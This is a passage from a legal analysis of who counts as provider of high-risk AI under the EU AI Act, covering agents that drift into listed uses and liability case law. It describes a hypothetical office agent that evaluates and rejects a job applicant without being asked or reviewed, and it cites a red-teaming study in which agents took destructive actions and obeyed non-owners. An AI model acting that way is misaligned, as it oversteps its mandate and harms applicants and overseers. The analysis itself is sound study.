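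The modification rule doesn't settle the matter either. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. The supplier could argue that it never assessed the assistant for recruitment, so the employer must have substantially modified the assistant. But the employer could reply that the draft guidelines already count recruitment among the assistant's purposes, so it changed nothing. The employer's argument is stronger if it uses the assistant as sold than if it adds new data or functions.

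A more serious objection is that the customer may have built a new system. The ordinary definition of a provider already covers a company that develops a system for its own use. The company in the CERRE example combined the assistant with a prompt template, a process for feeding in CVs and a ranked output. If that combination is a new system, the company is its provider, however the supplier marketed the assistant. Schnurr reaches the same result through the change-of-purpose rule, but he assumes that the assistant was not already high-risk.

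The supplier's wording therefore matters most to an employer that uses the assistant largely unchanged, for instance by giving recruiters access and a standard prompt, and less to a company that builds a separate product. The Act does not say how much a customer must add before it has developed a new system.

In DLA Piper's view, the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool. That view conflicts with the definition in Article 3(12). It would also remove the distinction, because every employer that chose to screen applicants with such a tool would set a new purpose.

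### Two cooperation duties and one exclusion

If the company has built a new system, the assistant is one of its components, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier. Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exemption for suppliers that exclude high-risk use. Schnurr therefore considers it unclear whether a supplier exempt under Article 25(2) still has a duty under Article 25(4).

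His companion paper proposes that suppliers should also be able to exclude high-risk use under Article 25(4). A supplier with a contract concerning the high-risk system could not rely on the exclusion if it had marketed its product for such uses, or had known of the use and accepted it. This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The legislators amended both Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) in 2026 and kept the release only in Article 25(2). The Act's preamble, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, states that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with high-risk providers "unless provided otherwise", which also suggests that a release must be stated.

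Article 25(4) is better read as governing the terms on which a supplier takes part in a high-risk system, without forcing it to take part. On this reading, a supplier that has forbidden the use of its assistant for recruitment can refuse an agreement and cut off access. If it knowingly keeps serving the recruiting tool, it must also agree on the assistance the company needs. Suppliers would remain free to choose their markets, but a company that had already built its tool on the assistant might have to rebuild it.

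The European Commission could resolve the conflict in its guidance. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it announced separate guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities in the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### What suppliers know about their customers' uses

A supplier can only cooperate with a new provider it knows about. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the supplier that it has modified a system or changed its purpose. The customer must register a high-risk system in the EU database, however, and the supplier might come across it there.

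He also thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a supplier to monitor everything that a large number of customers do through an API. The supplier may see documents and prompts without knowing what the customer does with the answers. For example, a request to compare two CVs could come from a recruiter or a careers adviser.

This is true of individual requests but less convincing for a tool that sends thousands of CVs with the instruction to rank them. Elsewhere in the Act, in explaining the new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, the European Parliament and Council suggest that providers that retain control through a platform or web interface could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. They imposed nothing comparable for recruitment, and customers have good reasons not to want a supplier reading applicants' CVs.

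Schnurr's proposed test could also discourage suppliers from checking how customers use their systems, because a supplier would lose the protection of its exclusion when it knows about and accepts a high-risk use. A test based on what the supplier should have noticed would avoid this, but suppliers would have to monitor customers more closely.

### Which authority supervises

If the supplier also developed the assistant's model, the AI Office normally supervises the supplier, while a national authority supervises an independent employer, even one that has become a provider. Both authorities may therefore have to decide whether the assistant was already high-risk when the employer licensed it.

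The AI Office and the national authority could disagree about whether the supplier had excluded recruitment clearly enough. If the AI Office accepted the exclusion, the supplier would have no high-risk duties. If the national authority also found the exclusion too weak, it would treat the employer only as a deployer, and neither company would have to carry out the conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 75, the authorities must cooperate, and the national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the article contains no rule on whose classification prevails.

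It is also uncertain who enforces the duty to cooperate. The AI Office is responsible for obligations "in relation to" the assistant, but the supplier's help concerns the employer's recruitment system, which the national authority supervises. It would be most practical for the AI Office to enforce the duty, since it already has access to the supplier and its documents.

The original Act did not include Article 25 in its list of breaches with fixed maximum fines. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final amendment names AI models in Article 25(4) and allows the AI Office to fine companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those outside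 the original list. A supplier that developed its own model could therefore be fined for refusing to cooperate, if the AI Office is responsible for that duty. A supplier that built its assistant on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority, whose powers to punish the same refusal may depend on national law.

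## When the use changes without anyone deciding it

An employer that builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant has chosen a new purpose for the assistant, and Article 25 of the AI Act makes the employer the provider. But a system can also end up in a high-risk use without anyone choosing it, when employees find new tasks for it, an update to one product changes how others behave, or an AI agent takes a step that nobody asked for. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission tells deployers to be "mindful" that they can become providers by modifying a system's purpose, but this helps only organisations that know they are modifying something.

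### Staff who find new uses for an assistant

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff screen and rank job candidates themselves, but they may use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also use it to compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

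If a vendor sold a product for making such comparisons, the product would be high-risk, because it would evaluate candidates. The harder question is whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose by the supplier's intention and materials, which a customer cannot rewrite. "Modifying" it must therefore mean that the customer gives the system a purpose of its own. The best evidence would be the customer's equivalents of the supplier's materials, such as internal instructions, training slides and shared prompts. The same use could then develop in three stages:

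- One recruiter compares two candidates with the assistant and tells nobody. The company has not given the assistant a new purpose.
- The recruiters share a comparison prompt, and their manager uses it too, but no company policy mentions it.
- The HR handbook tells recruiters to run every application through the prompt. The company has adopted the new purpose.

The second stage is harder. The recruiters work under the company's authority, so the company can hardly deny that their use of the assistant is its own. But using a system outside its intended purpose does not necessarily modify that purpose. If only written instructions counted as a modification, a company that wrote rules for fair comparisons would become a provider, while one that avoided asking what its recruiters did would not. Managers' knowledge of how recruiters use the assistant should therefore count as well.

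Schnurr's second example is a university whose lecturers use the assistant to write exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers against those solutions by hand. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The assistant never sees a student's answer, so it doesn't evaluate or profile anyone. However, every student who answered correctly could lose marks if a sample solution contains a mistake. The solution is much like a textbook answer key, and the lecturer still does the evaluating, at least if she checks it first. If she relies on it because she can't solve the exercise herself, the assistant has much more influence on the grades.

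### A low or a high threshold

With a low threshold, any regular contribution to a listed use would make the employer a provider. It would have to document and assess an assistant without knowing how it works internally. Schnurr warns that, because people use general-purpose systems for so many things, this could turn many deployers into providers and conflict with the Act's proportionate approach. Employers might respond by banning the assistant from HR departments, and some recruiters might then switch to private accounts, which their employers cannot monitor.

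With a high threshold, only a formal decision by the employer would count as a change of use. The assistant would then compare applicants even though nobody had tested it for that task. The employer would not have to give applicants the notice required of deployers of high-risk recruitment systems. Data protection law would still apply, but its rules on automated decisions would cover the comparisons only if recruiters drew strongly on them.

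Schnurr suggests that the outcome should depend on how significantly the system contributes to the broader process. This criterion accounts for the effect on applicants but not for whether the employer chose the use. A better threshold would combine the two, so that an employer becomes the provider if its managers know that staff regularly use the assistant for a listed task and let them continue, and if the output materially influences the results. A single comparison would not meet this threshold, but the shared prompt probably would. The weak point of this approach is that the word "modify" in Article 25 fits an instruction better than a failure to intervene.

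Routine compliance checks may miss this kind of change. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review a system's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. Its example is a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Connecting the records is a technical step that can prompt a review. But a recruiter can paste two CVs into an assistant she already uses without changing its tools or data access.

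### A chain of systems in a hospital

In Schnurr's hospital example, a planned update to one vendor's risk score affects systems that nobody has changed. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

| System | Task | Input from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Estimates a patient's risk of major complications and of death within 30 days | None |
| Anaesthesia adviser | Suggests doses during the operation | The risk score, so that it treats high-risk patients more cautiously |
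| Ward alarm | Warns staff if a patient deteriorates | The risk class, with looser limits for low-risk patients to avoid too many alarms |
| Bed planner | Supports decisions on beds and discharge | The ward alarm's estimate of deterioration |

Suppose the ward alarm treats a score above 10% as high-risk, and the update lowers an 80-year-old's score from 12% to 8%. The new score may be right, since the update improves accuracy for elderly patients. But the alarm now applies its looser limits to her, and its vendor may have tested those mainly on younger patients. The alarm could sound too late, and if its estimate of her condition is also wrong, the bed planner could suggest discharging her too early.

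Mila's policy brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives a similar example from finance. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a single sell order set off a chain reaction among trading algorithms that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned.

### The rule on split designs

Under paragraph 75 of the draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they are part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that would be exempt under Article 6(3) on its own loses the exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of such a decision in a high-risk use. Paragraph 90 repeats this in the part on the exemption. Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions keep the exemption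 if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case.

This works well against a vendor that splits its own product, for instance by selling product C as a separate CV reader, skills matcher and sorter.

The rule helps the hospital less. It is in the draft's part on Annex III, whereas clinical systems are usually high-risk because they are medical devices. All four systems in the example are already high-risk, so treating them as one system would not raise their tier. The hospital needs somebody to test the combined system, but paragraph 75 doesn't specify who the provider of that system is.

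The hospital is the most plausible candidate, because it connected the systems for its own use. But it would then have to show that a combination of four products it did not design meets the high-risk requirements. It could reply that it bought four assessed products and connected them as their vendors intended, since the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm were built to use a risk score. On that argument, those two vendors should have tested their products with the new scores, but they may not have known about the update. The vendor of the risk score can say that it never sold a combined system.

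Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents and tools. In the hospital, oversight would then fall on whoever runs the clinical information system that connects the four products.

Existing duties cover part of the problem. Schnurr points to the written agreements between suppliers and providers and to Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The hospital, as deployer, must also monitor the systems. This monitoring could reveal that the ward alarm has become less reliable, but only after patients have been exposed to it. Providers must also report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their own system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link is hard to establish when several interacting components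 cause the harm.

The rule on split designs could also affect vendors that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an employer links an accreditation checker to an interview scheduler so that only applicants with a valid licence get a slot. Each tool is exempt on its own, but together they filter applicants. Read literally, paragraph 90 removes both vendors' exemptions, even if neither knew about the link. That conflicts with paragraph 77, which makes the provider's intended purpose decisive. The better reading treats the combination as a new high-risk system and the employer as its provider, while both vendors keep their exemptions. Paragraph 75 supports this, because it refers to how the components "are configured".

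### Agents that choose their own steps

A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to an organisation's information systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose even if nobody deployed it for that purpose. He considers the change-of-purpose rule in Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

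In this argument, the supplier sells the agent for office work, and a user gives it an ordinary office task. To complete the task, the agent evaluates a job applicant, a student or a borrower. The supplier's materials do not include that use, and the user did not ask for it or expect it. Since Annex III generally requires an intended use, the agent has done what a high-risk system does but is not classified as one, and nobody has the provider's duties.

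There is some evidence that agents take steps nobody wanted. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which testers deliberately tried to make deployed agents misbehave. Agents with access to e-mail, a command line and a lasting memory carried out destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners. The study shows that agents can exceed their instructions when provoked, but it doesn't show how often they move into listed uses during normal work.

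The argument is also weaker if the listed use is a regular part of the user's job. A recruiter who tells an agent to deal with all her messages can hardly say that she didn't expect it to deal with applications, though an office manager who receives one stray application has a better case.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, so the rules for both apply and agents are not a separate category. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant, and says that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

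In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, doubted that the definition of an AI system covers agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission has the better argument, because the definition allows for varying levels of autonomy, and Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of it.

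This establishes that the Act applies to agents, but not which tier an agent falls into when it takes an unplanned step or who is responsible for that step.

### Two analyses of the gap

Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to the Act's treatment of models and systems as distinct technical objects to be regulated. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so they can grow after the sale without any increase in the provider's duties. In one of their examples, an agent analyses leasing contracts. If the same analysis is used in a lawsuit, it might count as evaluating evidence for a court, which could make the use high-risk.

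They also cite a study in which the appliedAI Initiative could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, and covered AI uses in general, so it is weak evidence about agents under the current rules.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini and colleagues, argues that an agent's legal duties depend on the field in which it works, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A provider should therefore start by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. In the paper's table of common agents, a personal assistant that drafts e-mail replies has only transparency duties under the AI Act, while a recruitment agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejections is high-risk, even though both may use the same technology.

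Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after the conformity assessment. Choosing among tools that the provider has documented and tested is not a substantial modification. Continued learning that alters the model may be one if the provider did not plan for the change. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent combines its tools in unforeseen ways or gradually changes its behaviour as it accumulates memories. EU product law treats a modification as a distinct event, such as a software update, but emergent drift may involve no such event. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

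They conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if they cannot trace such drift. This follows fairly directly from the requirements on logging, oversight and robustness. But those requirements do not apply to an e-mail agent that is not high-risk, so its provider may never notice that the agent has begun to evaluate applicants.

### Whether broad marketing closes the gap

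One reply is that many of these agents are already high-risk, because paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers systems that providers market broadly without consistent limits. A supplier that advertises an agent to "run your working day" and connects it to a company's e-mail and files would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody had intended the particular step. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise operators of general agent platforms either to restrict the intended purpose, by contract and technically, or to design for the most demanding tier they can foresee.

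The reply is convincing for agents that suppliers sell for any use, provided the final guidelines keep paragraph 12. It doesn't help if the supplier has consistently excluded recruitment. A person can read "do not use to assess applicants" and comply, but when an agent chooses the steps, the warning has no effect unless the supplier builds the limit into the software. Nannini and colleagues add that an instruction in the model's prompt is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The connection to the tool therefore has to lack the forbidden function.

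Paragraph 12 requires suppliers to describe limits but not to enforce them. An authority could argue that an agent with unrestricted tools "effectively provides for" the excluded use. But the European Commission applies those words to a provider's presentation, examples and positioning, so extending them to technical permissions would read them more broadly than the Commission does.

The rule on split designs does not close the gap either. In paragraph 75, the European Commission extends the rule to agents only if their linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". Paragraph 90 has the same limit when read together with paragraph 75, although its own wording denies the exemption to any system that is part of complex interconnected systems "such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning a purpose. It refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, but this is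 apparently an error for paragraph 75.

### "Clear my inbox"

An office manager tells an AI agent to "clear my inbox". The agent archives newsletters, answers two suppliers and finds an application for a warehouse job. It compares the CV with a job advertisement in an older message, concludes that the applicant "lacks two of the five required skills", sends the applicant a rejection and archives the application. The manager sees only a note that the inbox is empty.

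The agent has done the same as product D, the automatic rejection tool. Under the AI Act, the result depends on what the supplier and the employer did beforehand:

| Circumstances | Is the agent high-risk? | Who is the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier markets the agent for all office work, without consistent limits | Yes, under the draft guidelines | The supplier |
| The supplier sells it for e-mail and consistently excludes recruitment, and the manager gives only the general instruction | Probably not | Probably nobody |
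| The supplier excludes recruitment, but the employer has told the agent to answer job applications | Yes | The employer |
| The supplier excludes recruitment, and the manager discovers the rejections but lets them continue | Unclear | Possibly the employer |

In the second case, the manager used the agent for exactly what the supplier sold it to do, so she can hardly have modified its purpose. It is also unclear whether the rejection is a reasonably foreseeable misuse. That concept covers human behaviour and interaction with other systems, and the supplier could say that the manager behaved properly and the e-mail program worked normally. Even if the rejection did count, the duty to assess that risk applies only to high-risk systems.

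Data protection law gives a clearer answer because it doesn't depend on the supplier's intended purpose. The employer is the controller, and the applicant lost a chance of a job through a decision no person reviewed. She had not given explicit consent, and the employer would struggle to show that automation was necessary for a contract, because it could easily have read a single application. The rejection therefore probably breaches Article 22 of the GDPR. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies processes the content of communications, so the EU's ePrivacy Directive also applies.

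Narrower permissions could have stopped the agent from sending the rejection. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent that only summarises e-mails should have read-only access. Clearing an inbox also requires permission to move messages, but not to send them. Without permission to send, the agent could have left the rejection in the drafts folder, where the manager might have noticed it. The agent would still have evaluated the applicant, but a person could have corrected the result. A sent rejection is much harder to undo, because the applicant may already have read it and accepted another job.

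### What agent developers document

An authority investigating the rejection would need to know which actions the agent could take without confirmation and whether its supplier had tested it on job applications. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, records six categories of information about 30 widely used agents: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

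Citing the index, Nannini and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. These percentages may come from the index's 2024 edition, so they are best read as a rough guide. They also measure only disclosure, so some developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results. Even a published safety policy may not mention job applications, because a supplier that sells its agent only for e-mail has little reason to test how it handles them. The AI Act's high-risk rules would require the supplier to assess such risks and keep technical documentation, but only if the agent were already high-risk.

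## Liability when an output causes harm

The applicant whom an AI agent rejected while clearing an inbox may be able to sue even if nobody had a high-risk provider's duties under the AI Act. A court can award damages without placing the system in a risk tier. It decides whether somebody is liable for a particular loss, and in doing so it may treat the output as information, part of a product, a business's own statement or the work of an agent.

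### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products supplied after that date, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. But if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as newly supplied, so a substantial update could bring a chatbot from 2024 under the new rules.

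The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of e-books and media files.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The final text published by the Council of the EU lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless its owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Some of the earlier examples fall within the list and others don't:

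| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A skin app calls a melanoma harmless, and the cancer spreads | Yes, if the app is defective |
| An assistant recommends an unsuitable fund, and the user loses her savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A screening product rejects an applicant because of her age | No, because discrimination is not a listed harm |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, if the agent is defective |
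| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |

The directive will therefore rarely help anyone harmed by the four hiring products. Rejected applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the AI Act's classification rules, by contrast, a provider can keep a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose by consistently excluding it. A general assistant that is not a medical device because its provider makes no medical claims could still be defective if it tells a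 user to ignore a melanoma. The provider's exclusion of medical use would still be relevant because it affects what people may expect of the assistant, but it would not decide the case.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which can cover losses that the product liability rules do not. It would have harmonised how claimants obtain evidence and what they must prove. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and Council. Fault-based claims therefore depend largely on national law, and an investor who loses money on a chatbot's advice may have a better case in one member state than in another.

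### Wrong advice in a newspaper and from a chatbot

In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper printed a herbalist's tip to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service, for which the newspaper was only the medium, and did not concern the newspaper's own presentation or use. The Court left open whether the publisher could be liable on other grounds, such as fault.

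MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU over their AI* points out that AI companies may argue a chatbot's answer is likewise only information. The new directive gives this argument some support, because its exclusion of information has no exception for machine-written text.

The best argument against treating a chatbot like a newspaper is that a newspaper's safety as an object doesn't depend on whether its articles are true, but a chatbot's main function is to produce answers. If it regularly gives hours instead of minutes, the fault is in the software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) draws this distinction with variations on the horseradish case. If a platform's AI only displays another person's post with the wrong time, the exclusion for information should apply. If the AI writes the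 recipe itself from several sources, the platform should be liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The institute, a non-profit body of legal experts, would also allow liability where a badly trained algorithm selects the one wrong recipe among many correct ones.

The third variation is harder to defend, because every search engine selects other people's texts, and a newspaper editor who picks a bad article is not liable under *Krone*. The institute's distinction is more convincing for generated text, which has no other author to whom a court could attribute the mistake.

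Even then, the provider could argue that it supplies answers as a service, as a doctor or lawyer does, and the directive does not apply to services as such. The institute proposes to settle this by asking who uses the software, based on who chose it, decides when to run it, enters the input and primarily checks the output. A woman who asks a chatbot about her rash does all of this herself, so the chatbot is a product. When a hospital uses AI to examine tissue, the AI is its developer's product, but the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service.

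The last criterion is the weak point. People often ask a chatbot because they can't judge the answer themselves, so their supposed oversight may consist only of reading it. The other criteria still point towards a product. The institute calls its view tentative, and only the CJEU can settle the matter. Since the directive covers only products supplied after 9 December 2026, a ruling on a chatbot is probably years away.

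### After a customer modifies the system

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law sets the threshold for a substantial change. If it sets none, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

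Suppose a clinic licenses an AI office assistant, connects it to patients' photographs and lets patients use it to identify rashes. The clinic has probably become a manufacturer, but it can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part its changes did not affect, such as the underlying model. The assistant's supplier may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, unless it proves that the clinic's design or instructions caused the defect.

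When a customer turns an office tool into a system for recognising skin cancer, the Product Liability Directive can leave an injured patient with two defendants, the customer and the original supplier. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. But the supplier's component must itself be defective, and the supplier could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an office tool to recognise skin cancer. A clear exclusion of medical use would strengthen that argument. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the original provider ceases to be the provider of that system when the customer takes over the role.

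The original manufacturer also stays responsible for later defects in software that remains under its control, and the directive assumes it has control as long as it can supply updates. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce told MLex that this idea of control ignores how software develops and how much its features depend on its use. His objection is reasonable for customers' configurations, which a supplier may never see, but less persuasive for the model itself, because a supplier that can replace a model overnight is usually the only party able to correct it.

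### A chatbot's answer as a business's own statement

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

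In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot had told a customer. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough to apply elsewhere, since the tribunal did not need to know who had supplied the chatbot or how it worked.

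Defamation cases involve people who never used the chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist received a false answer from ChatGPT accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that it was false, and in May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the user kept the power to decide because he chose the prompt and judged the output. That explanation fits a careful journalist, but it would fit less well if an employer had believed the same answer and withdrawn a job offer.

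In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich went further, ordering Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), the court reasoned that the summaries rewrite existing material into new statements. This reasoning resembles the European Law Institute's distinction between displayed and generated text, although the court was dealing with reputation and the Institute with physical safety. The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it does not establish what Google would owe in damages.

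### Speech, products and Section 230

US companies can draw on two protections that Air Canada did not have, constitutional protection for speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", which protects a social network when a user posts a lie.

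Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, because the user's prompt helps to shape them. The argument for immunity seems weak when the false or dangerous statement is not in the prompt. US appeals courts disagree about algorithms that recommend other people's posts. One held in 2024, in a case against TikTok, that such recommendations can be the platform's own speech, while another refused in 2025 to separate Meta's algorithm from the content it distributed. A model that composes a new answer contributes more to the content than either algorithm did. A claimant can try to defeat Section 230 by arguing that the answer is the company's own speech, but that argument makes it easier for the company to invoke freedom of speech.

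That second defence came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed.

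This avoids the question of whether a sentence can be a product. It also leaves the line between design and content hard to draw, because a model's tendency to encourage a suicidal user is both a design choice and a pattern in what it says. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final ruling on either point.

Older US cases favour AI companies. *Unsettled Law* (2024) notes that courts have resisted treating information as a product, and in cases about books have asked whether the book was readable rather than accurate. The paper asks whether a chatbot should be treated differently because it adapts its answers to one person. That seems a good reason to treat it differently, because a chatbot may have been told that its user is in danger, which an author can't know about a particular reader.

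More recent cases focus more on design. The European Law Institute reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a case about the design of their platforms, and found that the design was a substantial factor in the claimant's harm. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. Such claims are multiplying, but many have settled and few have reached a final decision.

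### A screening vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a human resources software company, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

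Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. But US laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation by claiming that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

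She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of the provider of the e-mail service the employer uses to send the rejections.

The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims for lack of facts about Workday's intent. The remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful whatever its purpose.

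Agency normally requires that the principal, here the employer, can control the agent. This is a difficulty for Mobley because employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. But customers have similar powers over almost any supplier, including one that sells spreadsheets, so the argument depends more on the function employers delegate than on their control.

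Product D fits the theory well, because it rejects applicants before anyone at the employer sees their files. For tools that only recommend, such as product C, Chang would look at whether recruiters nearly always follow the output. A vendor's status would then depend on its customers' behaviour, as SCHUFA's does under data protection law. Chang suggests claimants could use a vendor's marketing as evidence, such as a statement that its product cuts recruiters' screening time by a given percentage.

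Claimants may also challenge recommendation tools under consumer reporting law. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, whose product suggests candidates to recruiters, under federal and Californian rules. If those rules apply, a score about an applicant would be a report on a person, and claimants would not need to prove that Eightfold acted as an employer's agent.

A general assistant is harder to classify. When a recruiter pastes in a CV and asks for a comparison, she has chosen the tool and the task, as she would with a spreadsheet. But the assistant also assesses whether the applicant has the required skills, which a spreadsheet does not do on its own. Under Chang's account, the supplier is probably not an agent as long as the recruiter makes the decision. A publisher of downloadable model weights would not be an agent either, because employers have delegated nothing to it.

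Mobley's case has continued to grow. In May 2025 the court provisionally approved a nationwide collective action on the age claims, after Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In 2026:

- In March the judge again held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring such age claims, according to HR Dive.
- In June she let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability there rests on its own conduct and does not depend on its customers being liable.
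- In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, as the case tracker Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. The rulings establish what applicants may try to prove.

### The case for relying on the courts

A provider classifies its system before any customer uses it, but a judge can look at how customers used it. This is useful for general-purpose systems, whose actual use can differ greatly from the provider's description. In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal had a screenshot of the answer and did not need to decide what the chatbot was for.

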